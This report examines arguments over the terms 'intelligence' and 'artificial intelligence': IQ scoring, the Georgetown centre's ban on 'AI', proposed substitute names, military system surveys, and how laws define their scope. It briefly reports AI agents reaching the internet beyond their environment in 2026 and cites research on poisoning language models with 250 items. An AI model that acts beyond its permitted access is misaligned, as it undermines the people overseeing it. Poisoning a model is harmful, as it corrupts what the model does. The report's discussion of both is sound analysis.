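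In education the evidence favors g more clearly. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* uses data on 35,932 Americans who took 59 tests as high school students around 1960 and later earned a degree. g correlated at 0.32 with their college grades, or 0.41 after corrections. The researchers then added the tests to g one at a time, and no test raised the uncorrected correlation by more than 0.03. A grammar test was among the few that helped. This method could miss small contributions that add up across many tests, which is one reason the results differ so much from those of Nye and colleagues. The grades were also self-reported, and the data are more than sixty years old.

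### One IQ or several scores

The choice of vocabulary has practical consequences when a psychologist tests a child. The Wechsler tests, widely used with children, produce a full-scale IQ and several index scores for areas such as verbal comprehension and processing speed. Suppose two children both have a full-scale IQ of 100. One scores close to 100 on every index, while the other scores 125 for verbal comprehension and 75 for processing speed. Many clinicians would say that the full-scale score accurately describes only the first child.

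Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2007) analysed the scores of children with learning disabilities, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or brain injuries. In *Interpreting Intelligence Test Results for Children with Disabilities*, they argued that clinicians should interpret such children's component scores and not their overall IQ. Kovacs and Conway likewise think a profile is more informative than a single overall score when a person's scores diverge, which their theory predicts is most common at high levels of ability.

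Marley Watkins has repeatedly criticized this practice. In 2006, Watkins analyzed the results of the 2,200 American children used to set the norms for the fourth edition of the Wechsler children's test. The general factor accounted for 71 percent of the variance the subtests shared and 38 percent of their total variance, and the narrower factors accounted for much less. Watkins, Glutting and Lei (2007) compared children with even and uneven profiles and found that the full-scale IQ predicted achievement in reading and mathematics about equally well for both.

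Measurement error is another reason to prefer the overall score. Suppose two index scores correlate with each other at 0.60 and each has a reliability of 0.90, meaning that children's scores on two equivalent versions of the test would correlate at 0.90. The average of the two scores then has a reliability of (0.90 + 0.60) ÷ (1 + 0.60), or about 0.94, while the difference between them has a reliability of (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.75. A clinician who describes a child by the gaps between scores is therefore relying on the least reliable numbers in the report.

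The two camps are partly answering different questions. Full-scale IQ predicts a child's school results better than separate ability scores do, even when those scores are uneven. But a teacher who needs to know why a child never finishes written work will learn more from a processing speed score of 75 than from an IQ of 100, if a second test confirms the low score.

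## Groups and scholars who stopped saying "artificial intelligence"

Psychologists who object to "intelligence" mostly want other psychologists to reason better, while people who object to "artificial intelligence" worry more about how the phrase is understood outside the field, including by journalists, voters and officials who buy software.

### The Georgetown decision

On March 17, 2022, the Center on Privacy & Technology announced that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Tucker called this a creative practice that she hoped would "support intellectual discipline", and denied that it was a creed or an attempt to create new taboos.

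Tucker's explanation starts with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed the Turing test in 1950. In the test, an interrogator questions a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. Readers usually take this as a test of whether a machine is intelligent. Tucker points out that Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and argues that he wanted to replace it rather than answer it. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would talk of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Tucker thought this prediction had come true, although no computer could yet reliably pass for a human.

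Tucker slightly overstates Turing's position. Bender notes that Turing called his new question "closely related" to the old one, so he had not simply changed the subject. Tucker's remark about computers is also out of date. She wrote it eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chatbots can now pass for people in short typed conversations. Neither point affects her main claim about why people started to talk this way.

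Tucker says that journalists and scholars now routinely write that machines judge, interpret and decide because technology companies marketed their products in those terms and dominated the market. In her view, the products were new because of enormous processing power and the data that weak regulation had let companies collect in huge quantities, not because of any scientific discovery. She quotes Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry, who dates the change to 2012, when large companies saw in an algorithm called AlexNet a way to expand their power and quickly rebranded machine learning as AI.

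As evidence of the harm, Tucker cites a 2021 brief on public misconceptions by the FrameWorks Institute, an American organization that studies how people understand social issues. She sorts most of the misconceptions into two kinds: people do not know what AI is, and they assume it is smarter than they are. People who talked with FrameWorks researchers about predictive algorithms stressed the need for "good data" but did not seem to realize that somebody had built the algorithm. They thought of prediction as a kind of divination. But people might misunderstand predictive software just as badly under another name.

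The Center adopted four guidelines for writing without the three terms, each with an example.

1. Staff should be as specific as they can about what a technology is and how it works. "Face recognition uses artificial intelligence" might become a statement that companies train algorithms on massive data sets to match pictures of faces. Where a full explanation would interrupt the argument or is beyond the staff's expertise, they refer readers to other sources.
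2. They should say so when a company or government is keeping them from understanding a technology. Instead of "employers are using AI to analyze workers' emotions", they might write that employers use software advertised as able to label emotions from photographs and video. They would add that they do not know how it works, because the sellers call that a trade secret.
3. They should name the companies responsible. The sentence about states that "use AI" to check the identities of unemployed people, which became one about ID.me and Amazon Rekognition, illustrates this rule.
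4. They should attribute actions to the people who build and use a technology, and never to the technology. "Machine learning" sounds like something a computer does on its own, so it might become "machine training", which sounds like something a person does with a machine.

The sentence about emotions improves the most, because it no longer presupposes that software can analyze emotions. But the improvement comes from the word "advertised" and the remark about trade secrets, and a writer could add both while still using "AI". The ban mainly pressures writers to find out what the technology is, because they can't just call it "AI".

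### Was the name marketing from the start?

Tucker criticizes what companies have done since 2012, but Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was already a marketing term in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal. In her account, McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would cover several different problems and appeal to a funder. They also wanted to distinguish themselves from Norbert Wiener, who called his related work cybernetics.

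AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning*, a web page that rebuts the claim in its title, quotes the proposal's opening request for a "2-month, 10-man study of artificial intelligence". The applicants based the study on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language and form concepts. According to Bender, they also planned to work on programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and machines that improve themselves.

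Bender objects that the word "conjecture" let the applicants avoid defining intelligence or giving any reason to think a machine could simulate it. That is true, but they did not hide their central assumption, since they labeled it a conjecture. The conjecture also explains the name, because it was the one ambitious idea the applicants had in common, and "artificial intelligence" is a reasonable description of it, whether or not they were likely to succeed.

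*The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) reproduces the accounts of two historians, Margaret Boden and Pamela McCorduck. According to Boden, the people at Dartmouth argued over five names for the field: cybernetics, automata studies, complex information processing, machine intelligence and artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who became two of the field's leading figures, preferred "complex information processing".

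McCarthy had a practical reason for his choice. He and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth applicants, had just edited a book of papers. McCarthy wanted to keep the word "automata" out of the title, but Shannon thought the alternatives too flashy, and they called it *Automata Studies*. Most of the papers they received were about automata theory in the narrowest mathematical sense, and hardly any were about language or games, which increasingly interested McCarthy. McCorduck, who interviewed him, writes that McCarthy felt he had learned his lesson and argued strongly for "artificial intelligence" both in the proposal and at the meeting.

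Artzi looked for something nefarious in this story and found only ordinary academic marketing and marking of territory. That seems right. McCarthy did choose the name for its effect on readers, but he meant other scientists. He wanted them to send him papers on the right subject, and a more sober title had just failed to attract them. Shannon's objection shows that the complaint about flashiness is older than the field.

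The name was not always good for business, either. Bender describes the "AI winters", periods when funders lost interest after researchers had promised too much, and says that work on particular problems continued through them, often without the AI label. The programmer Simon Willison recalls that universities used the term for decades, while people in industry tended to say "machine learning" or "deep learning" instead until large language models became prominent. His account supports Whittaker's story of a recent rebranding, though it puts the change some years later than she does. It does not fit the idea that businesses have used the name as a sales pitch since the 1950s.

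Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes Bender as saying that companies that say "AI" today mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Startups selling AI received 64 percent of the money that American startups raised in the first half of 2025, according to figures in her encyclopedia article. Those figures don't show whether investors were paying for the label or the products.

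### Four complaints

Critics of the name make several complaints, often in the same paragraph. Bender makes most of them, in the encyclopedia article and in a shorter essay with Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen.

One objection to the name "artificial intelligence" is that it leads people to expect too much. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, repeat a warning that the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave his colleagues in 1976. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove. He suggested that the researcher call it G0034 and then see whether he can convince anybody that it understands something. Michael Jordan, a prominent machine learning researcher, has a similar worry about the public. Slashdot's *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*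 quotes him as saying that people wrongly attribute recent progress to "some kind of intelligent thought in computers."

Bender's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by using simple rules to turn statements into questions, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realize that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private. Bender says people react this way because we have to imagine what a sentence's author was trying to convey in order to make sense of it, and we do this even when there is no author.

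This is a good explanation, but it makes the name look less important. Weizenbaum's secretary was responding to a conversation, and she would presumably have responded the same way if he had called the program an example of automata studies. But Bender and Inie mention research in which people expected more competence from "artificial intelligence" than from "decision support systems", so the label may add to the illusion.

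Bender's second complaint is that the name lumps unlike things together. People apply it to software that predicts the shapes of proteins, plays chess, transcribes speech, recommends films, matches photographs of faces and writes text, and also to software that supposedly identifies criminals from their faces. She argues that this suggests a single, flexible technology, when these are separate systems built for their own purposes. General-purpose chatbots have made it harder to defend the claim that the systems are separate. The shared name also helps salespeople, because a customer impressed by a fluent chatbot may be readier to believe in the criminal detector when both are called "AI".

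Broad words do not always have this effect. "Medicine" covers aspirin, chemotherapy and remedies that do nothing, but few people conclude that every medicine works because aspirin does. They have some idea of the differences, and medicines go through separate trials. Software buyers often lack both that knowledge and those trials, so Bender's worry is reasonable. More testing would help them as much as more specific names would.

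Another complaint is about labor. Bender cites an estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that about 80 percent of the effort in making a machine learning product goes into work on data. AlexNet, for example, relied on ImageNet, a huge collection of pictures that low-paid workers had labeled through Amazon's Mechanical Turk service. Google has used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles website visitors solve to prove they are human, to produce training data for self-driving cars. People also rate the outputs of language models so that developers can adjust the models, and some products sold as automatic have depended on people behind the scenes. Bender's examples include Amazon's checkout-free shops, which used workers in India. Translators have lost commissions and been offered work correcting machine translations instead, which pays less and takes almost as much work.

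Few product names, "shirt" included, mention the workers who made the product. Bender argues that "intelligence" also gives a false explanation, because it credits the machine with skill that came from people. "Automated", the replacement critics offer most often, has the same fault. Bender herself writes that presenting these products as automation hides the labor in them. Writers can fix this by mentioning the workers, whether or not they use the term "AI".

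Critics say that the name "artificial intelligence" helps people avoid responsibility. Bender cites Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders to prevent corruption. Bender argues that officials can automate the awarding of contracts if it is purely mechanical, but if it requires judgment, as it almost certainly does, they are neglecting a duty that voters gave them.

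There is little evidence that the name itself does this. Bender draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 gave four reasons why computers make it hard to hold anyone to account: many people contribute to a program, software licenses deny liability, people accept bugs as normal, and they are tempted to blame the computer. All four also apply to ordinary software, such as a payroll program. In the Albanian case, the title of minister probably did more to obscure who was deciding than the phrase "artificial intelligence" did.

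How a sentence is constructed may matter more than whether it says "AI". "AI rejected her claim" and "the algorithm rejected her claim" both leave out the agency that chose and used the software, while "the agency used AI to reject her claim" includes it. Tucker's fourth rule is therefore useful even to people who ignore the ban. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji take this approach in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group. They criticize the habit of calling everything "AI" and want writers to treat these systems as products, not people, but they still use "generative AI". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) likewise recommends more operational language in policy but keeps "AI" in its title.

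A sentence can follow Tucker's fourth rule and still name the wrong person. Bender cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who coined "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an accident who takes the blame for a failure the company could have prevented. The safety driver in a self-driving car can be such a person.

### Substitute names

The Georgetown guidelines contain no new name for AI in general. Other critics have tried to supply one.

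The most memorable alternative is SALAMI, for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", which Stefano Quintarelli, a former member of the Italian parliament, proposed in November 2019. The acronym makes grand questions sound ridiculous, as in the novelist James Enge's *Is this SALAMI Intelligent?* The day after Quintarelli's proposal, Giacomo (2019) objected on an Italian mailing list that "learning" was still too anthropomorphic and that the systems were real software, with bugs, rather than algorithms. He suggested "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences", which kept the acronym.

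A few Italian writers adopted the word "SALAMI". Pievatolo (2024) uses it seriously in *Uomini, dati e SALAMI*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, for instance when writing that SALAMI exaggerate biases instead of correcting them. An author on Poliverso, an Italian social network, uses it for ChatGPT and its competitors to avoid crediting them with more ability than they have, but has to explain to readers that it refers to systems based on artificial intelligence.

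In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) proposes replacing or dropping individual words. He thinks terms like "learning" and "recognition" do no harm among specialists, who treat them as technical vocabulary, but cause problems when they reach journalists and politicians, who take them more literally. For those audiences, he would avoid technical terms with a much richer everyday meaning, human verbs such as "think" and "decide", and words familiar from science fiction, such as "android". He would replace "decision" with "calculation" and "communication" with "signalling", and drop "autonomy". Rehak admits that a completely new vocabulary is unrealistic, because many of the old terms are established in the science.

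One of his examples is a 2018 crash in California in which a Tesla hit a parked police car while its driver was using "autopilot" and not watching the road. Rehak believes that very few people would have expected the car to drive itself if Tesla had called the feature "assisted driving". He may be right, but "autopilot" is the name of a particular product, so the example also shows that a specific name can mislead as badly as a general one.

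Hunger (2023), in *Unhype Artificial 'Intelligence'!*, proposes replacements for the field's basic terms, including "automated pattern recognition" for "artificial intelligence" and "weighted network" for "neural network". Hunger tests wording by imagining it in a headline. "Can artificial intelligence be creative?" stops sounding like a serious question when "statistics" replaces "artificial intelligence".

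The reformers disagree about which words are safe:

| Usual word | Tucker | Rehak | Hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (artificial) intelligence | a description of the particular system | "automated", for "intelligent" | "automated pattern recognition" |
| learning | "training" | "changing" or "improving configuration" | "conditioning" or "auto-refiguration" |
| recognition | "matching" | "detection" | keeps "recognition" |

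Tucker replaces "learning" with "training", which Rehak lists among the words to avoid. Hunger's alternative, "conditioning", comes from Pavlov's experiments with dogs, and a colleague pointed out that a conditioned dog at least knows it will get a treat. Hunger conceded that the word was not precise enough, wondered whether he had arrived in "language hell", and acknowledged that "learning" may have no direct replacement.

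Some of the substitutes are less accurate than the words they replace. In computer vision, face detection means finding a face in a picture, while face recognition means working out whose face it is. That difference matters a great deal to a civil liberties group, which would lose it by following Rehak's advice but keep it by using Tucker's "matching". Hunger suggests "node or weight" for "neuron", but only "node" is accurate, because weights are numbers attached to the connections between nodes.

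The bigger difficulty is scope. "Automated" is too broad, since it applies to a dishwasher. "Automated pattern recognition" excludes some of what people call AI, as Hunger admits in a footnote. One example is a program that plans a delivery route by searching through the possibilities. "Machine learning" is also too narrow. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *What We Talk About When We Talk About AI* rejects it as a general term because expert systems, which apply rules that people have written, do not improve with experience. SALAMI includes those systems because it covers "machine inferences" as well as learning. But that makes it an umbrella term for the same mixture of things, so Bender's complaint about lumping fully applies to it. Link and Think (2024) proposes "mechanical intelligence", which has the same problem and also keeps the disputed word "intelligence".

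The GNU Project, which Richard Stallman founded to promote free software, rejects the term "artificial intelligence" only for some systems. Its *Words to Avoid (or Use with Care)* accepts the term for systems that understand and reason within some domain, however small. It recommends "bullshit generators" for ChatGPT and similar systems, which in its view produce smooth text without understanding it, and "generative systems" for those that make art. Stallman said in an interview published by Techrights (2025) that the distinction is needed because businesses use "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term to confuse systems that have some intelligence with systems that have none. In a January 2026 talk, reported in Slashdot's *Richard Stallman Critiques AI, Connected Cars, Smartphones, and DRM*, he called language models "generators".

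This proposal would keep the phrase but use it correctly, which requires a test for understanding. The GNU Project's test is whether people have checked the output against the facts. A program that recognizes a disease in an image of tissue qualifies because scientists have compared its judgments with experimental results. Even the systems that choose what social media users see qualify, because the companies have confirmed that these systems increase "user engagement". By that standard, language models are now hard to exclude. People run the code these models write and put their mathematical proofs through mechanical checkers, and much of the work passes. Stallman could reply that correct output is not understanding, but that would also exclude the tissue program and the social media systems.

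Bender and Inie print "AI" in quotation marks, as Spearman did with "intelligence" a century ago. They propose no replacement noun and instead ask writers to say what people use a system to do, with its input and output where that helps. They prefer "functionalities" to "capabilities", and "good for" to "good at", because "good at" suggests that the model has skills. After discussing a longer article by Inie, Bender and a colleague, Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, kept "AI" but resolved to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools", to remind people that companies sell them for profit.

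Bender and Inie's advice is easy enough to follow when describing one system and one use, but comparisons take more care. In their view, a hospital choosing between two transcription programs should not say that one makes fewer mistakes, because software does not make mistakes. The hospital could say that one program's transcripts contain fewer wrong words, which is at least as clear.

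## Naming the particular system in research and law

One reason to avoid the term "AI" is that it is imprecise. A claim about "AI" may be true of one system and false of another, so whether it is right can depend on which system the reader has in mind. This argument applies to praise as well as criticism, and a person can accept it without distrusting technology companies or their marketing.

AI Myths gives the example of Predictim, a company that said it used advanced artificial intelligence to screen babysitters. That description would have given parents little idea what to ask. More specifically, Predictim's software analyzed candidates' social media posts and photographs and gave them risk scores for things like bullying and drug abuse. A parent who knows this can ask whether the software recognizes irony or how often it misreads photographs. Software that British police used to find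 nude pictures, for example, kept mistaking sand dunes for them.

### A survey of military systems

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument using military systems. If the armed forces alone use "AI" for systems with little in common, the word will be even less useful in debates that also cover hospitals and schools. The paper's survey is deliberately loose and groups the systems by what soldiers and officials do with them.

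Decision support systems help people interpret information and choose what to do. Clearview AI, which says it has collected 10 billion images of faces, has offered its facial recognition system to Ukraine. Facial recognition may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. Primer sells a program that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarizes it, but the program may flag a harmless regional expression as suspicious. Lavender, an Israeli system, scores and ranks people as possible targets, using evidence such as their phone records and frequent changes of address. Wood and colleagues worry that officers using systems like this will follow the ranking instead of deciding for themselves whom to kill.

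An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. It doesn't advise anyone, so the main worry is whether it works. In an emergency, the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a target without its operator, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make 3.7 to 9.25 hours of film, and doubt that so little footage is enough. The calculation isn't much use, because they also think the frames were probably carefully chosen stills, and 800,000 varied pictures are far better for training than nine hours of continuous film. But their objection is specific enough to check, unlike most objections to "military AI".

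Systems that support missions have other weaknesses. A program that predicts when aircraft need repairs learns from past records, but the data from an aircraft that crashes may be lost, so the program may be least reliable at predicting the worst failures. For automatic refueling in the air, the main question is whether it is technically possible. Programs that learn war games by playing millions of them can find strategies that no commander would think of and that nobody can explain.

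Military offices use language models to answer emails, write reports and search documents. The German armed forces have iFinder, whose maker says its chatbot cannot make things up because it works from validated documents. Wood and colleagues reply that a language model generates probable text, so it can misstate even an accurate document.

They conclude that researchers and officials should drop "AI" as far as possible and say which system they mean and what people use it for. They cite Tucker's explanation of the Georgetown rules with approval.

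### A search tool and a missile

The US Department of Defense has so many policies that its intelligence agency compared reading them all to reading *War and Peace* more than 100 times. A search tool called GAMECHANGER finds the documents relevant to a task and identifies policies that conflict or repeat one another. It uses a large language model mainly to interpret queries and retrieve documents, and much less to write.

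The Cheongeom missile produces no text, so the most common complaint about language models, that they make things up, does not apply to it. The complaint hardly applies to GAMECHANGER either, as long as the tool shows people the original documents. If the tool paraphrased them, the complaint would be serious, because replacing a legal term with an everyday synonym can change what a rule allows. The main objection to the missile is that it may destroy the wrong vehicle and kill the people inside, whereas a GAMECHANGER user can search again if the tool misses a rule.

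Other objections apply to both systems. Both learned from examples, so either may fail in conditions the examples did not cover, and somebody may have tampered with the examples. Wood and colleagues cite research in which 250 poisoned items were enough to compromise a language model, and they conclude that using such models even for routine office work is "highly risky". Yet a few pages earlier they say that GAMECHANGER meets a real need without raising many concerns. Both remarks can be right only if how people use a model matters more than what kind of model it is. They seem to agree, since they say that context usually matters more than the system itself, but they leave context out of their survey for reasons of length.

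The systems they survey also have more in common than their conclusion suggests. Skewed or incomplete training data is a problem for facial recognition, targeting and aircraft maintenance. They predict that drone swarms will raise "any concerns relating to AI as such", though the article argues against talking about AI as such.

Researchers who avoid "AI" sometimes name the algorithm, such as a random forest or a neural network. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, finds this useful for technical purposes but thinks these algorithms are "qualitatively of the same kind". He adds that a trained system depends on its data as well as its algorithm. Two neural networks with the same design need different names for most purposes if one is trained on pictures of tanks and the other on pictures of tumors.

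A critic should name whatever the criticism is true of, which may be one missile or every system that learns from examples, so the most precise name is not always the narrowest.

### What protesters mean by "AI"

Vandals painted "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Posters at other protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) ask what exactly these people oppose and find three kinds of indeterminacy in the word "AI".

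- **Referential:** the word does not consistently refer to the same things. A speaker can move from a chatbot to a data center to an imagined superintelligence without noticing the change of subject.
- **Conceptual:** people have not agreed on the conditions that something must meet to count as AI. Definitions based on learning, reasoning or autonomy draw the boundary in different places.
- **Ontological:** the things people call AI may have no common nature, and may belong together mostly because of history, institutions and marketing.

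None of these implies the others. Gardeners can agree about which plants in a flower bed are weeds, although weeds share no botanical nature. Before 2006, astronomers had no agreed definition of "planet", but they had little trouble knowing which objects the word referred to.

The paper's clearest example of a harmful confusion is a claim in AI's favor. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in a 2026 interview that people would soon use a lot more fossil fuel, but that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix answer that the programs most useful for modeling the climate and monitoring wildlife are mostly small predictive ones. The demand for new data centers comes from large language models, which need far more energy and have so far done little for the climate. Huang is using the benefits of the small programs to justify the energy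 that the large ones consume. This objection will be weaker if large models become useful in climate research, but Huang would still have to show that they do.

Luccioni and LaCroix also believe that protesting against "AI" helps the industry. In their view, slogans against AI present it as a single thing with a will of its own, which is the same picture companies encourage. Executives who warn that their products could end civilization are also advertising how powerful those products are. Protesters who repeat the warning make it more convincing, and people forget about the managers who decided to build a data center or release a product. For example, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had developed got onto the internet to examine datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure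 look like a quirk of the technology.

That complaint is fair, but Luccioni and LaCroix offer no evidence that protests have strengthened the industry, and some of what they report suggests otherwise. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data center construction, partly because of public opposition. People can evidently object to a particular data center without being clear about what AI is. With a loose slogan, neighbors concerned about water and illustrators who fear losing work can also march together. Some of the people who warn of catastrophe have nothing to sell, as Luccioni and LaCroix partly acknowledge when they mention warnings from the field's most revered researchers.

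### How a law defines its scope

Luccioni and LaCroix overstate the problem when they say that if "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies, policies meant to govern it will "systematically (and necessarily) fail". Weeds are not a unified class of plants, but governments control them by listing species. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves welcome a rule in the European Union's AI Act that makes companies mark what their systems generate. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the marks must be machine-readable, and the rule covers synthetic text, images, audio and video.

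*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019), originally titled "A legal definition of AI", argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define what a law covers. Schuett, a German legal scholar, starts with six requirements for a legal definition. It must not cover things that need no regulation, because EU law has to be proportionate, or leave out things that do need it, because the law would then be ineffective. It must be precise and understandable, so that people can know their obligations. It should also be practicable, meaning that a court can apply it with little effort, and flexible enough to survive technical progress.

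Existing definitions of AI work poorly for regulation. Defining AI as any system that can achieve goals includes game-playing programs, which hardly need regulating. It also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians, because it fails to achieve its goal.

Schuett would start from the risks a law is meant to reduce and define its scope by their causes. These may be techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They may be uses, such as facial recognition by the police, or capabilities, such as being able to move physical objects. His verdicts are as follows:

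| Requirement | "AI" | Techniques | Uses | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not too broad | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not too narrow | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

The specific terms are more precise, but each is too narrow. Schuett recommends combining them, as in a law about "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", a technique that uses labeled examples. Combining terms makes a law less likely to be too broad but more likely to be too narrow, because a system has to meet every condition. The police could avoid this law by buying software trained without labeled examples, even though a wrongful arrest based on that software would do the same harm.

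Schuett thought the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already worked much as he recommended. It defined AI, but the definition was an "empty shell", and the substance was in a list of techniques and a list of high-risk uses. The final Act (European Union, 2024) dropped the list of techniques and defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Lists of uses still largely determine which systems the Act regulates. In guidelines on the definition, the European Commission (2025) says that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

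### Laws about decisions and uses

Some laws regulate automated decisions without needing to define AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can get around this restriction by having a clerk review the computer's recommendations. Schuett shows why effects matter by comparing two virtual assistants, one that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays and one that can buy things. Only the second is likely to need consumer protection rules, even if both run on the same model.

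The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is broader in this respect. It covers "automated decision-making technology", which it defines as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Its duties apply when the output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Organizations must tell people that they use the technology. If a decision goes against someone, the organization has thirty days to explain the technology's role in plain language. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado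 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The statute does not use the words "artificial intelligence." An advantage is that a person denied a loan because of a simple formula may have the same rights as one denied because of a neural network. But the definition is so broad that legislators still had to separate AI from ordinary software by adding fourteen exclusions, among them calculators, firewalls and spell-checkers. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they need human analysis and do not use machine learning, foundation models or large language models.

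Chatbots are also exempt if they are not marketed or intended for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. An employer who has a chatbot rank job applicants would presumably lose the exemption. The law can therefore apply to a program in one office but not in another, which is consistent with Wood and colleagues' emphasis on use.

The change of vocabulary came with weaker duties. The new law repealed Colorado's 2024 AI Act before that act took effect and, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), dropped its requirement for impact assessments. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from the federal government and industry that the old law was too prescriptive. Legislators could have kept the assessments and changed only the words, so the repeal is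 not an argument against specific terms, but it shows that businesses can like those terms too. Luccioni and LaCroix cite the new statute as an example of a well-targeted law but still call it by the old law's name, the "Colorado AI Act".

Other laws name a single use. San Francisco and Boston were among the first American cities to ban their own agencies from using facial recognition, and Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 targets AI models that generate sexual images of children. A general definition of AI would add very little to laws like these.

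### What a list leaves out

Anyone who replaces "AI" with a list needs a way to decide what belongs on it. Wood and colleagues adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition, in which an AI system generates outputs such as predictions or decisions, learns from data and improves its own behavior. They reject a rival definition, that AI means building agents that do the right thing, because a toaster does the right thing when it toasts bread. But their own usage does not fit Floridi's definition, because they count older programs that follow hand-written rules as a kind of AI, and many of those do not learn from data. They also use the term "AI-enabled" throughout for decision support and weapons, to distinguish them from the kinds that existed for decades without machine learning.

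This makes the title of their paper awkward but doesn't weaken its main argument. Jensen likewise needed only a rough idea of mental ability to choose his tests. A survey can start with a vague word and end with precise ones, as long as nothing important depends on borderline cases. Much more depends on those cases in a law, but Colorado's legislators managed without the word, although they needed those exclusions to do so.

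A list can also omit something lawmakers later want to regulate. The AI Act bans certain practices by name, but its original list did not include making fake sexual images of real people. The Council of the EU (2026) was still negotiating a ban in April 2026. Oralytics' *6 Things the Council Just Changed in the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that from December 2026, more than two years after the Act's publication, the amended Act prohibits systems that generate such images without consent or generate child sexual abuse material.

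A general word would not have closed this gap, because the image generators already counted as AI systems under the Act and the list of bans still did not mention what people were doing with them. Lawmakers can prepare for unlisted cases by imposing a general duty, such as not selling unsafe products, or by making the list easy to amend. Luccioni and LaCroix recommend the second approach and point to the Montréal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Panels of experts reviewed the science regularly, and governments were still amending the treaty in the 2010s.

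Listing uses works least well for systems without a particular use. Schuett concedes that it would be less fruitful for AGI, and he doubts that anyone can define general intelligence precisely enough for a law. He suggests regulating capabilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition is too broad by his own standard, because it includes a chess program that improves by playing itself. The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, because a company can release one before anybody knows what most customers will do with it. Until its uses are known, regulators and developers can only assess what the model can do.

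## Describing AI by what it can do

Developers can test a general-purpose model one capability at a time without deciding whether it is intelligent. Some people who expect a great deal from AI, including executives whose companies set out to build AGI, also prefer to talk about specific capabilities.

### Developers who dislike "AGI"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". By August he was saying that the term was not useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). At a conference that summer he complained that people define AGI differently, adding that even the same person "often will define it differently" (AI Magazine, 2025).

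He changed his mind more gradually than these dates suggest. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes an interview from the same January in which he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said he preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress. These run from chatbots and "reasoners" to systems that can do the work of a whole organization. PYMNTS still claimed in its headline that an OpenAI model had passed the "AGI threshold". Altman also had a commercial interest in the definition, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time weakened Microsoft's rights once OpenAI had achieved AGI.

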